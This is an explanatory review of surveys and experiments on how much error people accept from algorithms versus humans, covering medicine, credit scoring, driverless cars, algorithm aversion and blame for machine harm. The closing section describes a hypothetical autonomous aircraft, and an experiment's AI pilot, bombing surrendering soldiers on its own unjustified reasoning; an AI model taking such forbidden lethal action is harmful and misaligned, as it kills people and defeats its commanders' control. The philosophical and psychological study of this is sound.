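Specialists sometimes compare AI with the best of their own profession. In Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 52% of 122 Australian dermatologists said that an AI helping them with diagnosis should be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist. Almost every dermatologist would fail that test. Only 38% set the bar that high for an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The difference makes sense, since a nurse has more to learn from an average dermatologist than another dermatologist does. (The response rate was only 16%, so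 the exact percentages could easily be off.)

### When accuracy has to compete with other things

Unlike these surveys, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease…* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) made respondents give something up in return for accuracy. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, and patients with one form of it need regular scans to decide whether they should have another injection. The survey used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much people value each feature of a service from how they rank whole packages.

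Each package combined an error rate, a waiting time for the result, a first reader (human or AI) and a second reader (human, AI or nobody). Participants ranked 13 of the 54 possible combinations. The analysis then gave each option for these four features a score, and the sum of a package's scores predicts how much people like it.

| Feature | Average score of each option | Average weight in the ranking |
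|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%: +0.86; 10%: +0.07; 20%: −0.93 | 34.4% |
| Second reader | Human: +0.90; AI: +0.74; nobody: −1.65 | 33.6% |
| Waiting time | 1 day: +0.20; 2 days: +0.10; 4 days: −0.30 | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human: +0.01; AI: −0.01 | 10.9% |

Suppose one clinic has a human reader with a 5% error rate and no checker, and another has an AI reader with a 10% error rate and a second AI to check it. If both are equally fast, the first clinic scores 0.01 + 0.86 − 1.65, or −0.78, and the second scores −0.01 + 0.07 + 0.74, or +0.80. The average participant would choose the AI reader with a checker over the unchecked human, despite its doubled error rate. Participants may have valued checking partly because they assumed it would catch some errors and make the results more accurate.

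The weight of 10.9% for the first reader seems odd, because the scores for human and AI are almost identical. It probably arises because the weights are averages of how much each participant cared. If half of them prefer a human and half prefer an AI, their preferences cancel out in the average scores but not in the weights. Careless ranking would have the same effect.

The participants were volunteers from the mailing list of a patients' charity. Of the 374 who started, only 181 finished, and some said the ranking was too hard. A minority wrote that humans should make decisions about humans. The lowest error rate offered was 5%, so nobody could insist on zero. Still, the results suggest that at least some patients will treat a machine's errors much like a person's when they have to weigh errors against other factors.

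A Danish survey using the same kind of method produced a rather different result (Ploug and colleagues, 2021). When asked about medical AI, respondents cared most that physicians keep ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, then that the AI can be explained, and then that it has been tested for discrimination. Accuracy was not in the top three. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the macular study never offered patients a choice about who would be responsible. People might be happy for a program to read their scans and still want a doctor to be responsible for the result.

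### Credit, jobs and reoffending

The largest survey comparing the errors people would accept from algorithms and from human experts is from Germany. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) describes how interviewers visited a representative sample of 3,086 people and read the questions aloud. Some questions were about Schufa, the German credit-scoring agency. Respondents imagined 100 people who were insolvent. They guessed how many Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent, then gave the most such mistakes they would accept. They answered the same two questions about solvent people whom Schufa might rate as insolvent.

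The interviewers then asked about three other tasks: judging whether applicants suit a job, whether offenders will commit another crime, and whether insurance customers live healthily. They told a randomly chosen half of the respondents that a computer program made these judgments, and the other half that a human expert did.

Respondents expected about 20 to 30% of the algorithms' decisions to be wrong but were willing to accept only 5 to 7%. They were about as strict with human experts, so the results show small differences rather than a general double standard. For example, respondents accepted slightly fewer errors from a hiring algorithm than from a personnel manager. People over 29 generally accepted one or two more errors in 100 from experts than from algorithms, while younger people tended to accept about four more in 100 from algorithms.

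This survey is better evidence than the Copenhagen poll. Its sample was far larger and represented the whole country, and each respondent heard about either the program or the expert, so the questions didn't invite a comparison. The result counts against the idea that people are stricter with machines simply because they are machines, though people may still have a double standard in medicine or driving, where a mistake can kill them.

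The credit question also shows how hard these percentages are to interpret. About 21 of every 1,000 people in Germany fail to repay a loan in a given year. On average, respondents wanted the algorithm to catch 20 of the 21 and would let it wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. Schufa reports an accuracy of 0.81, which means that its score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen reliable payer 81% of the time. Rebitschek and colleagues assumed for simplicity that Schufa's two error rates are equal, which would make each 19%.

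| Of 1,000 people | Average that respondents would accept | Schufa, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught, of 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Others wrongly flagged, of 979 | 58 | 186 |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 8% |

The algorithm flags 78 people, but only 20 of them would default, so its positive predictive value is 20/78, or about 26%. About three in four people refused a loan would have repaid it. The same system sounds fairly strict when described as wrongly flagging 58 out of 979 people, or about six in 100. A respondent who was happy with "six in 100" might well have objected to "three in four".

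Rebitschek and colleagues report a required predictive value of 63%, whereas the average error rates give 26%. The figures differ because the researchers calculated the value separately for each respondent and then took the average. Suppose there are only two respondents, and both want to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters. Anna accepts no wrongly flagged people, so her predictive value is 20/20, or 100%. Ben accepts 116, so his is 20/136, or about 15%. The average of their predictive values is about 57%. But on average they accept 58 wrongly flagged people, which gives a predictive value of 20/(20 + 58), or about 26%.

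The gap arises because the predictive value falls steeply with the first few false alarms and then levels off. Anna's refusal to accept any false alarms therefore raises the average of the individual predictive values a lot, but lowers the average number of false alarms by only 58. Both figures are correct, since 26% is the predictive value a bank would get if it adopted the average error rates, and 63% is the average of the predictive values implied by each respondent's answers.

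Anyone who accepts two or more wrongly flagged people in 100 ends up with a predictive value of about 50% or less. The average predictive value could therefore reach 63% only if roughly a quarter of respondents, or more, accepted at most one in 100. So the average limit of about 6% combines the answers of many people who wanted almost no errors with those of others who would allow quite a lot.

Self-interest probably influenced some of the answers. People who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let a hiring algorithm pass unsuitable applicants, and people with higher incomes accepted fewer errors in credit scoring. But respondents accepted more wrongly flagged payers than missed defaulters, even though almost all Germans pay their debts, so the only error they could face is being wrongly flagged. Rebitschek and colleagues find this puzzling. Perhaps people answer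 as if they were running the bank, because the question describes the bank's problem.

The order of the questions may matter too. Everyone guessed the current number of errors before giving a limit, and those who guessed higher also accepted more errors. Someone who has just guessed that 25 in 100 decisions are wrong might say "ten" to mean only that the system should do much better. The guesses were often far off. Nearly half of respondents overestimated the accuracy of Schufa's score, and 61% overestimated that of COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending. Some of them would presumably have set a different limit if they had known the true figure.

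### How safe a driverless car has to be

The best-known figure for driverless cars is that people want them to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. It comes from a survey of 499 people in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). According to Claims Journal, the respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China.

The researchers calculated the "four to five times" figure by comparing two groups, and no respondent stated it directly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, considered ordinary cars, and the rest considered driverless ones. Each saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a line showing how acceptance fell as the risk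 rose. They used this to estimate the risk that a given share of each group, such as half, would accept. That risk was four to five times lower for driverless cars.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar result. The table gives the yearly road deaths per 100,000 people that half of each group would accept.

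| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths at the time | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Accepted with human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Accepted with driverless cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The last two rows show a double standard, at least in these samples. Chance decided which kind of car each person considered, so differences between the groups of participants probably don't explain it. In the first two rows, half of the Korean participants would accept no more than about an eighth of the deaths that human drivers were already causing, and half of the Chinese participants no more than about a ninetieth. If these were firm limits, they would have to stay off the roads. Liu and colleagues conclude that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need to get around.

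Some participants may also have struggled with the numbers. Few people have much feel for the difference between one death in 100,000 and one in a million, so "four to five" is less precise than it looks. The ratio was lower for less serious accidents. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

Liu and colleagues then tested the figure more directly. Korean students imagined a taxi ride and rated their willingness to take it from 1 to 10. Willingness was 6.1 for a taxi with a human driver and 4.6 for a self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the average human driver. In another group, who imagined a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, willingness was 5.6, which was not significantly different from the score for the human-driven taxi. This group found the risk equally acceptable, but still felt more fear and dread about the self-driving taxi.

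A car that is five times as safe causes 80% fewer deaths, and one that is four times as safe causes 75% fewer. Both figures are close to the threshold in the 75% policy that Kalra and Groves modelled. That policy usually saved fewer lives than the 10% policy, so following the public's stated wishes could lead to many more deaths.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff and colleagues looked for reasons behind such high demands in three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people imagined using a ride-sharing service such as Uber and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much safer than the average driver their ride would have to be. At 0 the accident rate was average, at 50 it was half the average, and at 100 there were no accidents. About half answered for a self-driving car and the rest for a human driver.

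Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Even fewer would ride with a human driver who was 10% safer than average, so the 11% figure does not by itself show distrust of machines. Many Americans ride with ordinary taxi drivers without asking that they be safer than average. A double standard appeared only at higher levels of safety, with more people accepting a human driver than a self-driving car when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

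Respondents also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which seems far too high but could in principle be right, because a few terrible drivers can make nearly everyone else better than average. Suppose nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has 21. If they all drove like the typical driver in the group, the total would fall from 30 to 10, or by 67%.

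However, they can't make nearly everybody better than the median. In the second study, 896 people therefore estimated the percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76, but it would have been about 50 if everyone had judged correctly. This is the better-than-average effect, most people's tendency to think they are better than most others at common tasks such as driving.

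In both studies, people who considered themselves safer drivers demanded more safety from a self-driving car. This is reasonable for those who really are very safe. But if most drivers overrate themselves, many will turn down a car that would have made them safer. The link might also be partly due to the sliders, because some people may push every slider towards the top.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct the mistake. About half of the 1,925 participants read an explanation of the better-than-average effect that used driving as one of its examples. Those who read it rated themselves safer than about 61% of drivers, compared with 73% among those who hadn't. They were also less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly differed, and the researchers detected no effect there.

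People's high opinion of their own driving explains only part of the safety they want from self-driving cars. The average participant in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues attribute this gap to algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that does as well or better, but that term describes the gap more than it explains it. The lower trust that Liu and colleagues measured is a more specific explanation, although it leaves open why people trust the car less when they know it is equally safe.

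Part of the answer may be that people object more strongly to harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, who offered people a choice between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first, even though its total chance of a bad outcome was nearly twice as high. They might react the same way to a car that its makers advertise as a safety measure. If so, a single acceptable error rate would not capture their stronger objection to this kind of harm.

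### Whether people would stick to their answers

These answers had no consequences for anyone. The Korean and Chinese participants presumably went on using roads they had called unacceptably dangerous, and the Dutch doctors went on seeing patients with chest pain. The stated limits may therefore reflect what people would like more than what they would insist on. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers becoming comfortable, sometimes too comfortable, soon after getting into a self-driving car. Most people in these surveys had never been in one. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so researchers can compare what people say with what they do.

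Sliders create problems of their own. On the slider in the first American study, a car at position x has an accident rate of 1 − x/100 times the average, so it is

1 / (1 − x/100)

times as safe as the average driver. At 50 it is twice as safe, at 75 four times, at 90 ten times and at 95 twenty times. Moving the slider from 90 to 95 doubles the demand, but it looks like a small adjustment. Someone who thinks of 95 as a good mark in an exam could ask for a car twenty times as safe as a human driver without realizing it. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people misread this scale as a ranking of drivers, and they changed it for the second study. But the new slider ended at "Only if it were 100% safe", which isn't the same as being safer than 100% of drivers.

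A vaguer question can make people seem much less demanding. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), only 24.1% of 170 respondents called it "extremely important" that the AI tools they use at work be accurate, and 8.8% said so about tools in their private lives. The survey didn't define accuracy or ask for an error rate, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many errors to allow. The gap between work and private life suggests that people adjust their standards to the setting, perhaps because mistakes at work have worse consequences.

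The most serious weakness is that respondents usually gave up nothing by being strict, as when they wrote "0" in the Swedish survey's box for missed emergencies. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that a medical AI could be useful without beating people, because it might save staff time or give more patients access to care. The questionnaire could instead have asked: "Nurses currently miss 16 of 100 emergencies. A program is available that would miss eight, with no more false alarms. Should the clinic use it?" Someone who had written "0" might easily say yes. The two answers would be consistent if they had taken the first question to be about what a good program should achieve, but not if they had meant that any program with a single miss should stay switched off, which would leave eight more emergencies undetected.

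Respondents to the chest-pain questions could ask for fewer of both kinds of mistake at once, so their two numbers don't reflect the usual trade-off between them. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson remarks that a program could catch every serious disease by declaring that "everyone is sick", but it would then be useless. The public asked for no missed emergencies and also for half of the other patients to stay at home. If no program can do both, it is unclear from the answers which demand respondents would relax. The women in the mammography interviews did face this choice and preferred more false alarms, so a demand for 100% may reflect a sincere priority even if people haven't thought carefully about the exact number.

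Nobody could confirm that a program had met the demand either. A program that misses one emergency in 100 would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of catching all 300 emergencies in a trial. As a rule of thumb, a perfect score on n cases shows with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. It would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and no number of them would show that it is zero. A hospital could, however, test whether a program meets the physicians' limit of five misses in 100.

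## Experiments: how people react when a machine errs or decides a moral question

Someone who writes "0" in a questionnaire about missed emergencies has probably never watched a program miss one. Experiments can give people something like that experience by showing them a machine's mistakes, or a story in which a machine makes a grave decision. Researchers then compare their reactions with those of people who saw a human do the same.

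### Watching an algorithm get it wrong

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as university admissions officers. Participants saw real data about past business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same data.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

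People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own forecasts didn't make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves, although their forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles on average and the model's by 23. Betting on the model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, where their average error was nearly twice the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that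 allowed this comparison, the difference could be due to chance.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because before seeing any forecasts, participants in the larger airline study expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this kind of expectation a "perfect automation schema", which leads people to treat any error as proof that a system is inadequate. But participants also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 states exactly right when people got about two. Those who saw results lowered both estimates but consistently lost confidence only in the model. They also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may be why they forgave the human errors.

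### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named after their title. They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise the guess. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. (Both were true, because the algorithm simply averaged people's guesses.) The researchers measured how far each person moved:

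weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 150 has moved 10 of the 23 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 43%. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. They also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting which songs would be popular and whom a stranger would find attractive. Academic researchers who tried to predict the result for attraction expected people to prefer human advice.

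Logg and colleagues then used the airline task without showing anyone how well the model performed. 88% of participants bet on the model over another person, and 66% bet on it over themselves. These results are compatible with the 2015 studies, where people who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were roughly indifferent.

One group in these experiments resembles the people who would work with a triage or bail program. These 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source when they made forecasts. Members of the public who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than the professionals, who mostly ignored it.

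Knowing that an algorithm is imperfect may not be enough to put people off. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that, in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published beforehand), researchers created the best conditions they could for aversion to appear and found appreciation instead. One possible reason is that people can follow advice partway, whereas participants in the 2015 studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

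The largest attempt to reconcile the findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to require attention to someone's individual circumstances. When either condition wasn't met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

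Most moral decisions about individuals seem to belong in the second group, since a defendant or a patient usually wants the decision-maker to consider their individual case. But according to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task needed a personal approach. The participants in the original studies might have given different ratings, so the pattern is weaker evidence about what they were thinking.

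Experiments with newer AI systems give mixed results, partly because researchers define aversion differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45.1% of a public sample and 44.4% of a sample from West Point, the American military academy, rejected correct advice from an AI, which the study counts as algorithm aversion. But people also discount advice from other people, so without a group that got the same advice from a human, we can't tell from these figures whether participants rejected the advice because it came from an AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) varied what participants knew about whether a human or an algorithm had answered economic questions, and found no general preference for the human answers.

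*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) separates people who reject an algorithm that generally does better than a human from those who prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better. The second group may only be guessing about accuracy, and good evidence could change their preference, but the first group's preference is harder to explain.

### Gambling on a perfect answer

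Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose an explanation that doesn't require people to dislike machines. They suggest that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

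Suppose the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of the error's size. An algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half.

| | Errors | Average error | Average disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | always 4 | 4 | √4 = 2 |
| Person | 0 or 9, equally likely | 4.5 | (√0 + √9)/2 = 1.5 |

The person makes larger errors on average but causes less displeasure, so anyone who feels this way will choose the person. The miss of 9 is more than twice the algorithm's usual miss but feels only one and a half times as bad, and the perfect answers bring the person's average displeasure below the algorithm's.

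Someone would choose the algorithm only if the square root of its error were below 1.5, which means an error below 2.25, or half the person's average error. In this example, they would require the machine to be twice as accurate as the person purely because they value perfect answers so highly. They would require the same of a steady machine if the alternative were an erratic machine.

The example also shows why unpredictable tasks put people off algorithms. People choose the algorithm if the task is predictable enough for the algorithm to be off by only 1. When the task is harder to predict, even the best possible algorithm will be off by more, and its error may exceed 2.25, while people can still hope that a human guess will be exactly right.

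Dietvorst and Bharti tested these ideas in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of these studies. When two forecasting models had the same average performance, people preferred the one with a better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. In other studies, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the researchers made outcomes harder to predict, people were more likely to choose their own forecasts, even if they recognized that the algorithm did better on average.

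People also seem to judge an algorithm against a target when they should compare it with the alternative. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants believed that an algorithm would beat their own forecasts but still used their own after learning that it usually missed their performance goal. This is a milder form of the demand for certainty, since participants held the algorithm to a standard that they didn't apply to themselves.

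If the explanation is right, better technology won't necessarily solve the problem, because no algorithm can remove the uncertainty about, for example, whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. Dietvorst and Bharti say, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, that winning people over in uncertain fields is "not a case of waiting until technology improves".

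Diminishing sensitivity doesn't fit all the evidence. In the 2015 airline study, people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, so diminishing sensitivity alone would have led them to choose it, yet seeing it err still put them off. Rebitschek and colleagues also found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in their German survey, where people's tolerance of algorithms' errors was unrelated to their taste for risk. But that survey asked how many wrong decisions people would accept, while Dietvorst and Bharti mostly studied how far a forecast was from the truth.

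The distinction matters for moral decisions because many of them, such as whether to convict someone, are right or wrong rather than off by some amount. Diminishing sensitivity could still affect how people judge a record of such decisions. Suppose that judges in half of a country's courts wrongly jail none of every 100 defendants, and judges in the other half wrongly jail nine. A program would wrongly jail four in every court. Someone whose reaction grows with the square root of the number of errors in each court would keep the judges, even though they would jail one more innocent person for every 200 defendants.

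Caring less about each additional unit of error sometimes makes sense. A traveller who misses the last train by 50 minutes is hardly worse off than one who misses it by five. But the ninth innocent prisoner suffers as much as the first, so occasional perfection is a bad reason to prefer one court over another.

### Surgery, parole and missile strikes

Most people would see little moral significance in a forecast about business students. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) used stories in which lives or liberty were at stake. In most of its nine studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it. The table gives average ratings from five of the studies.

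| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky operation on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Same operation | Child recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Terrorist survives, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery story, a child faces permanent paralysis, the operation has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants rated a computer that chose the operation and saved the child slightly lower than a doctor who made the same choice but whose patient died. This comparison is rough because the ratings come from separate studies with slightly different wording. In another study, the missile strike ended either well or badly. Both the officer and the computer got higher ratings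 when it ended well, but the gap between them didn't change significantly.

Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion isn't due to people assuming that machines will make worse decisions. The stories with good endings don't quite establish this, because a single success may be luck. A participant could be glad that the child recovered and still think the computer was a poor choice for the next patient. The parole story also described the human committee as including legal and mental health experts, while the computer was a general-purpose machine for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making", so some people may have preferred the committee for its expertise.

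Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think machines lack a full mind. They distinguish agency, the ability to think and plan, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or fear. Participants in the parole study rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and the committee 3.88 and 3.70. Statistical analysis linked the computer's lower ratings to lower acceptance. In the story with the successful operation, only agency made a significant difference.

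This is weaker evidence of cause than the difference between human and machine, because the study randomly assigned which decision-maker people read about, but not how much mind they saw in it. Someone who already disliked the idea of a computer choosing surgery might have rated its mind lower for that reason. One study tried to change perceived mind directly by having the computer speak in an expressive voice and describe its emotions. This raised its rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine also unsettles people, which might have cancelled out any benefit.

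People may distrust machines partly because they expect them to give utilitarian moral advice, which favors whatever produces the best total outcome, even if that means harming someone. The title of Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* states the main findings of four studies with 2,604 participants. The expectation may be wrong for current language models, many of which were reluctant to break moral rules when Sauter and Schirmer tested them.

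### Better records, advice and control

Telling people a machine's success rate can make them much more willing to let it decide, depending on how the rate is presented. Bigman and Gray asked one group to choose between a doctor and a computer that both made successful decisions 75% of the time, and only 7% chose the computer. In another group, the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. There, 72% chose the computer, and 28% chose the doctor even though the doctor's decisions would fail five times as often.

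The effect disappeared when each participant rated only one decision-maker. Participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that the doctor or computer they were rating succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate made no significant difference to the ratings of either. Since a doctor with a 95% success rate was not rated significantly more acceptable than an average one, the ratings probably reflected views about who has the right to decide more than who would decide best. Ratings of this kind can't be converted into an acceptable error rate.

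Limiting the machine to advice was more popular. Of 100 people who read the surgery story, four wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. This arrangement can keep much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a doctor with a 75% success rate follows a computer with a 95% success rate in four cases out of five, and picks the cases to overrule no better than chance. The overall success rate would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75%, or 91%. It would be higher if the doctor could tell when the computer was wrong.

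Adding a human to the process doesn't always make people more willing to use a machine's advice. In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, it made no difference. Participants already had the final say over their answers, so they may have had little need for another person to check the algorithm.

People also become more willing to use an algorithm if they can alter its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, and again paid them for accuracy. Even slight control over the imperfect algorithm's forecasts reduced aversion, and the size of the change people could make hardly mattered. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm later.

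This works well for forecasts, because someone who can change a number by only a few points can't do much damage. But a doctor deciding whether to operate, or a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner, can only accept the machine's recommendation or reverse it, so giving them control brings a greater risk of replacing a good decision with a bad one.

Explaining how the algorithm works might also help, but Dietvorst and colleagues pointed out that transparency could backfire by making it obvious that the algorithm will sometimes err.

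### From online stories to real decisions

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. In the driving study, the two groups read nearly identical text, but the driver was a human for one group and a computer program for the other, so the difference in their ratings must come from that change. If a survey finds that distrustful people use fewer machines, something else, such as age or a bad experience, could explain both.

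But the experiments show only how changing a word in a story affects people's answers, and Bigman and Gray's participants were Americans and Canadians who mostly earned 20 or 30 cents for answering online. As in most of the surveys, they lost nothing by rejecting the machine. The forecasting studies used real money, but choosing badly in the admissions task cost people an average of only 40 cents. Someone waiting for an operation might care much more about a 20-point difference in success rates, or even more about having a human decide.

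Some evidence suggests that judging a machine is different from relying on one. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, the preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* likewise separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it, and uses the distinction to interpret conflicting results.

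Real choices also differ in what people can compare. A hospital board choosing a triage system may see its error rate next to the nurses', much like the participants who mostly chose the 95% computer. A patient usually meets only one decision-maker and may first hear about the system when it makes a mistake. The board could therefore accept a program that the public rejects, without either group having changed its mind about how many errors are acceptable.

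## Experiments: who is blamed when a machine causes harm

If a triage nurse wrongly tells a man to stay at home and he dies, his family can blame the nurse, but if a program gave the advice, they might blame the program, the company that made it, the hospital that bought it, or nobody. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) uses a similar fatal triage error to introduce a philosophical dispute about whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system does. Psychologists have studied whom people blame in practice. Their findings could also matter for error rates, because fear of blame might lead people to reject a machine that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

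### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

People are usually to blame only for things they had some control over. If a careful driver has her car checked regularly and a wheel still comes off, the crash isn't her fault. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) describes how the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle in 2004 to machines that learn. The behaviour of such a machine changes over time and is hard to predict, so its designers, owners and users may have too little control over it to deserve blame. Blaming the machine itself seems to make little sense. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame.

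In 2007, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they don't justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argued that the programmer and the commanding officer might both be innocent, because blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. No one could punish the aircraft either, because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing.

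In 2016 John Danaher added the psychological claim that people want to see somebody punished for a serious harm, whether or not anybody deserves it. When nobody does, there is a "retribution gap" between what people want and what justice allows. Danaher worried that people would then punish someone innocent, or that companies would encourage them to blame the robot. He also worried that people might lose faith in the law if their desire for punishment went unsatisfied often enough.

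Other philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. Sven Nyholm compares the user of a machine to a supervisor, who is sometimes responsible for what a subordinate does. Experiments can test Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, and Danaher's prediction that they would look for someone to blame anyway. They can't settle which philosophers are right about who deserves blame.

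### A war crime in three countries

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an experiment. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human. The rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were. A question about causal responsibility preceded each question about moral responsibility, so that participants would distinguish the two. The final sample was 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans.

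Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether Woods or EMEX2 did it. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods. The table gives these differences in standard deviations.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much less responsible EMEX2 was than Woods | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
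| How much more responsible the general was if he sent EMEX2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People blamed EMEX2 less than a human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow was therefore wrong about how most people react, at least in these three countries. The results fit Danaher's prediction better. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general was about the same whether the pilot was EMEX2 or a human, as if the blame EMEX2 escaped had shifted to the general.

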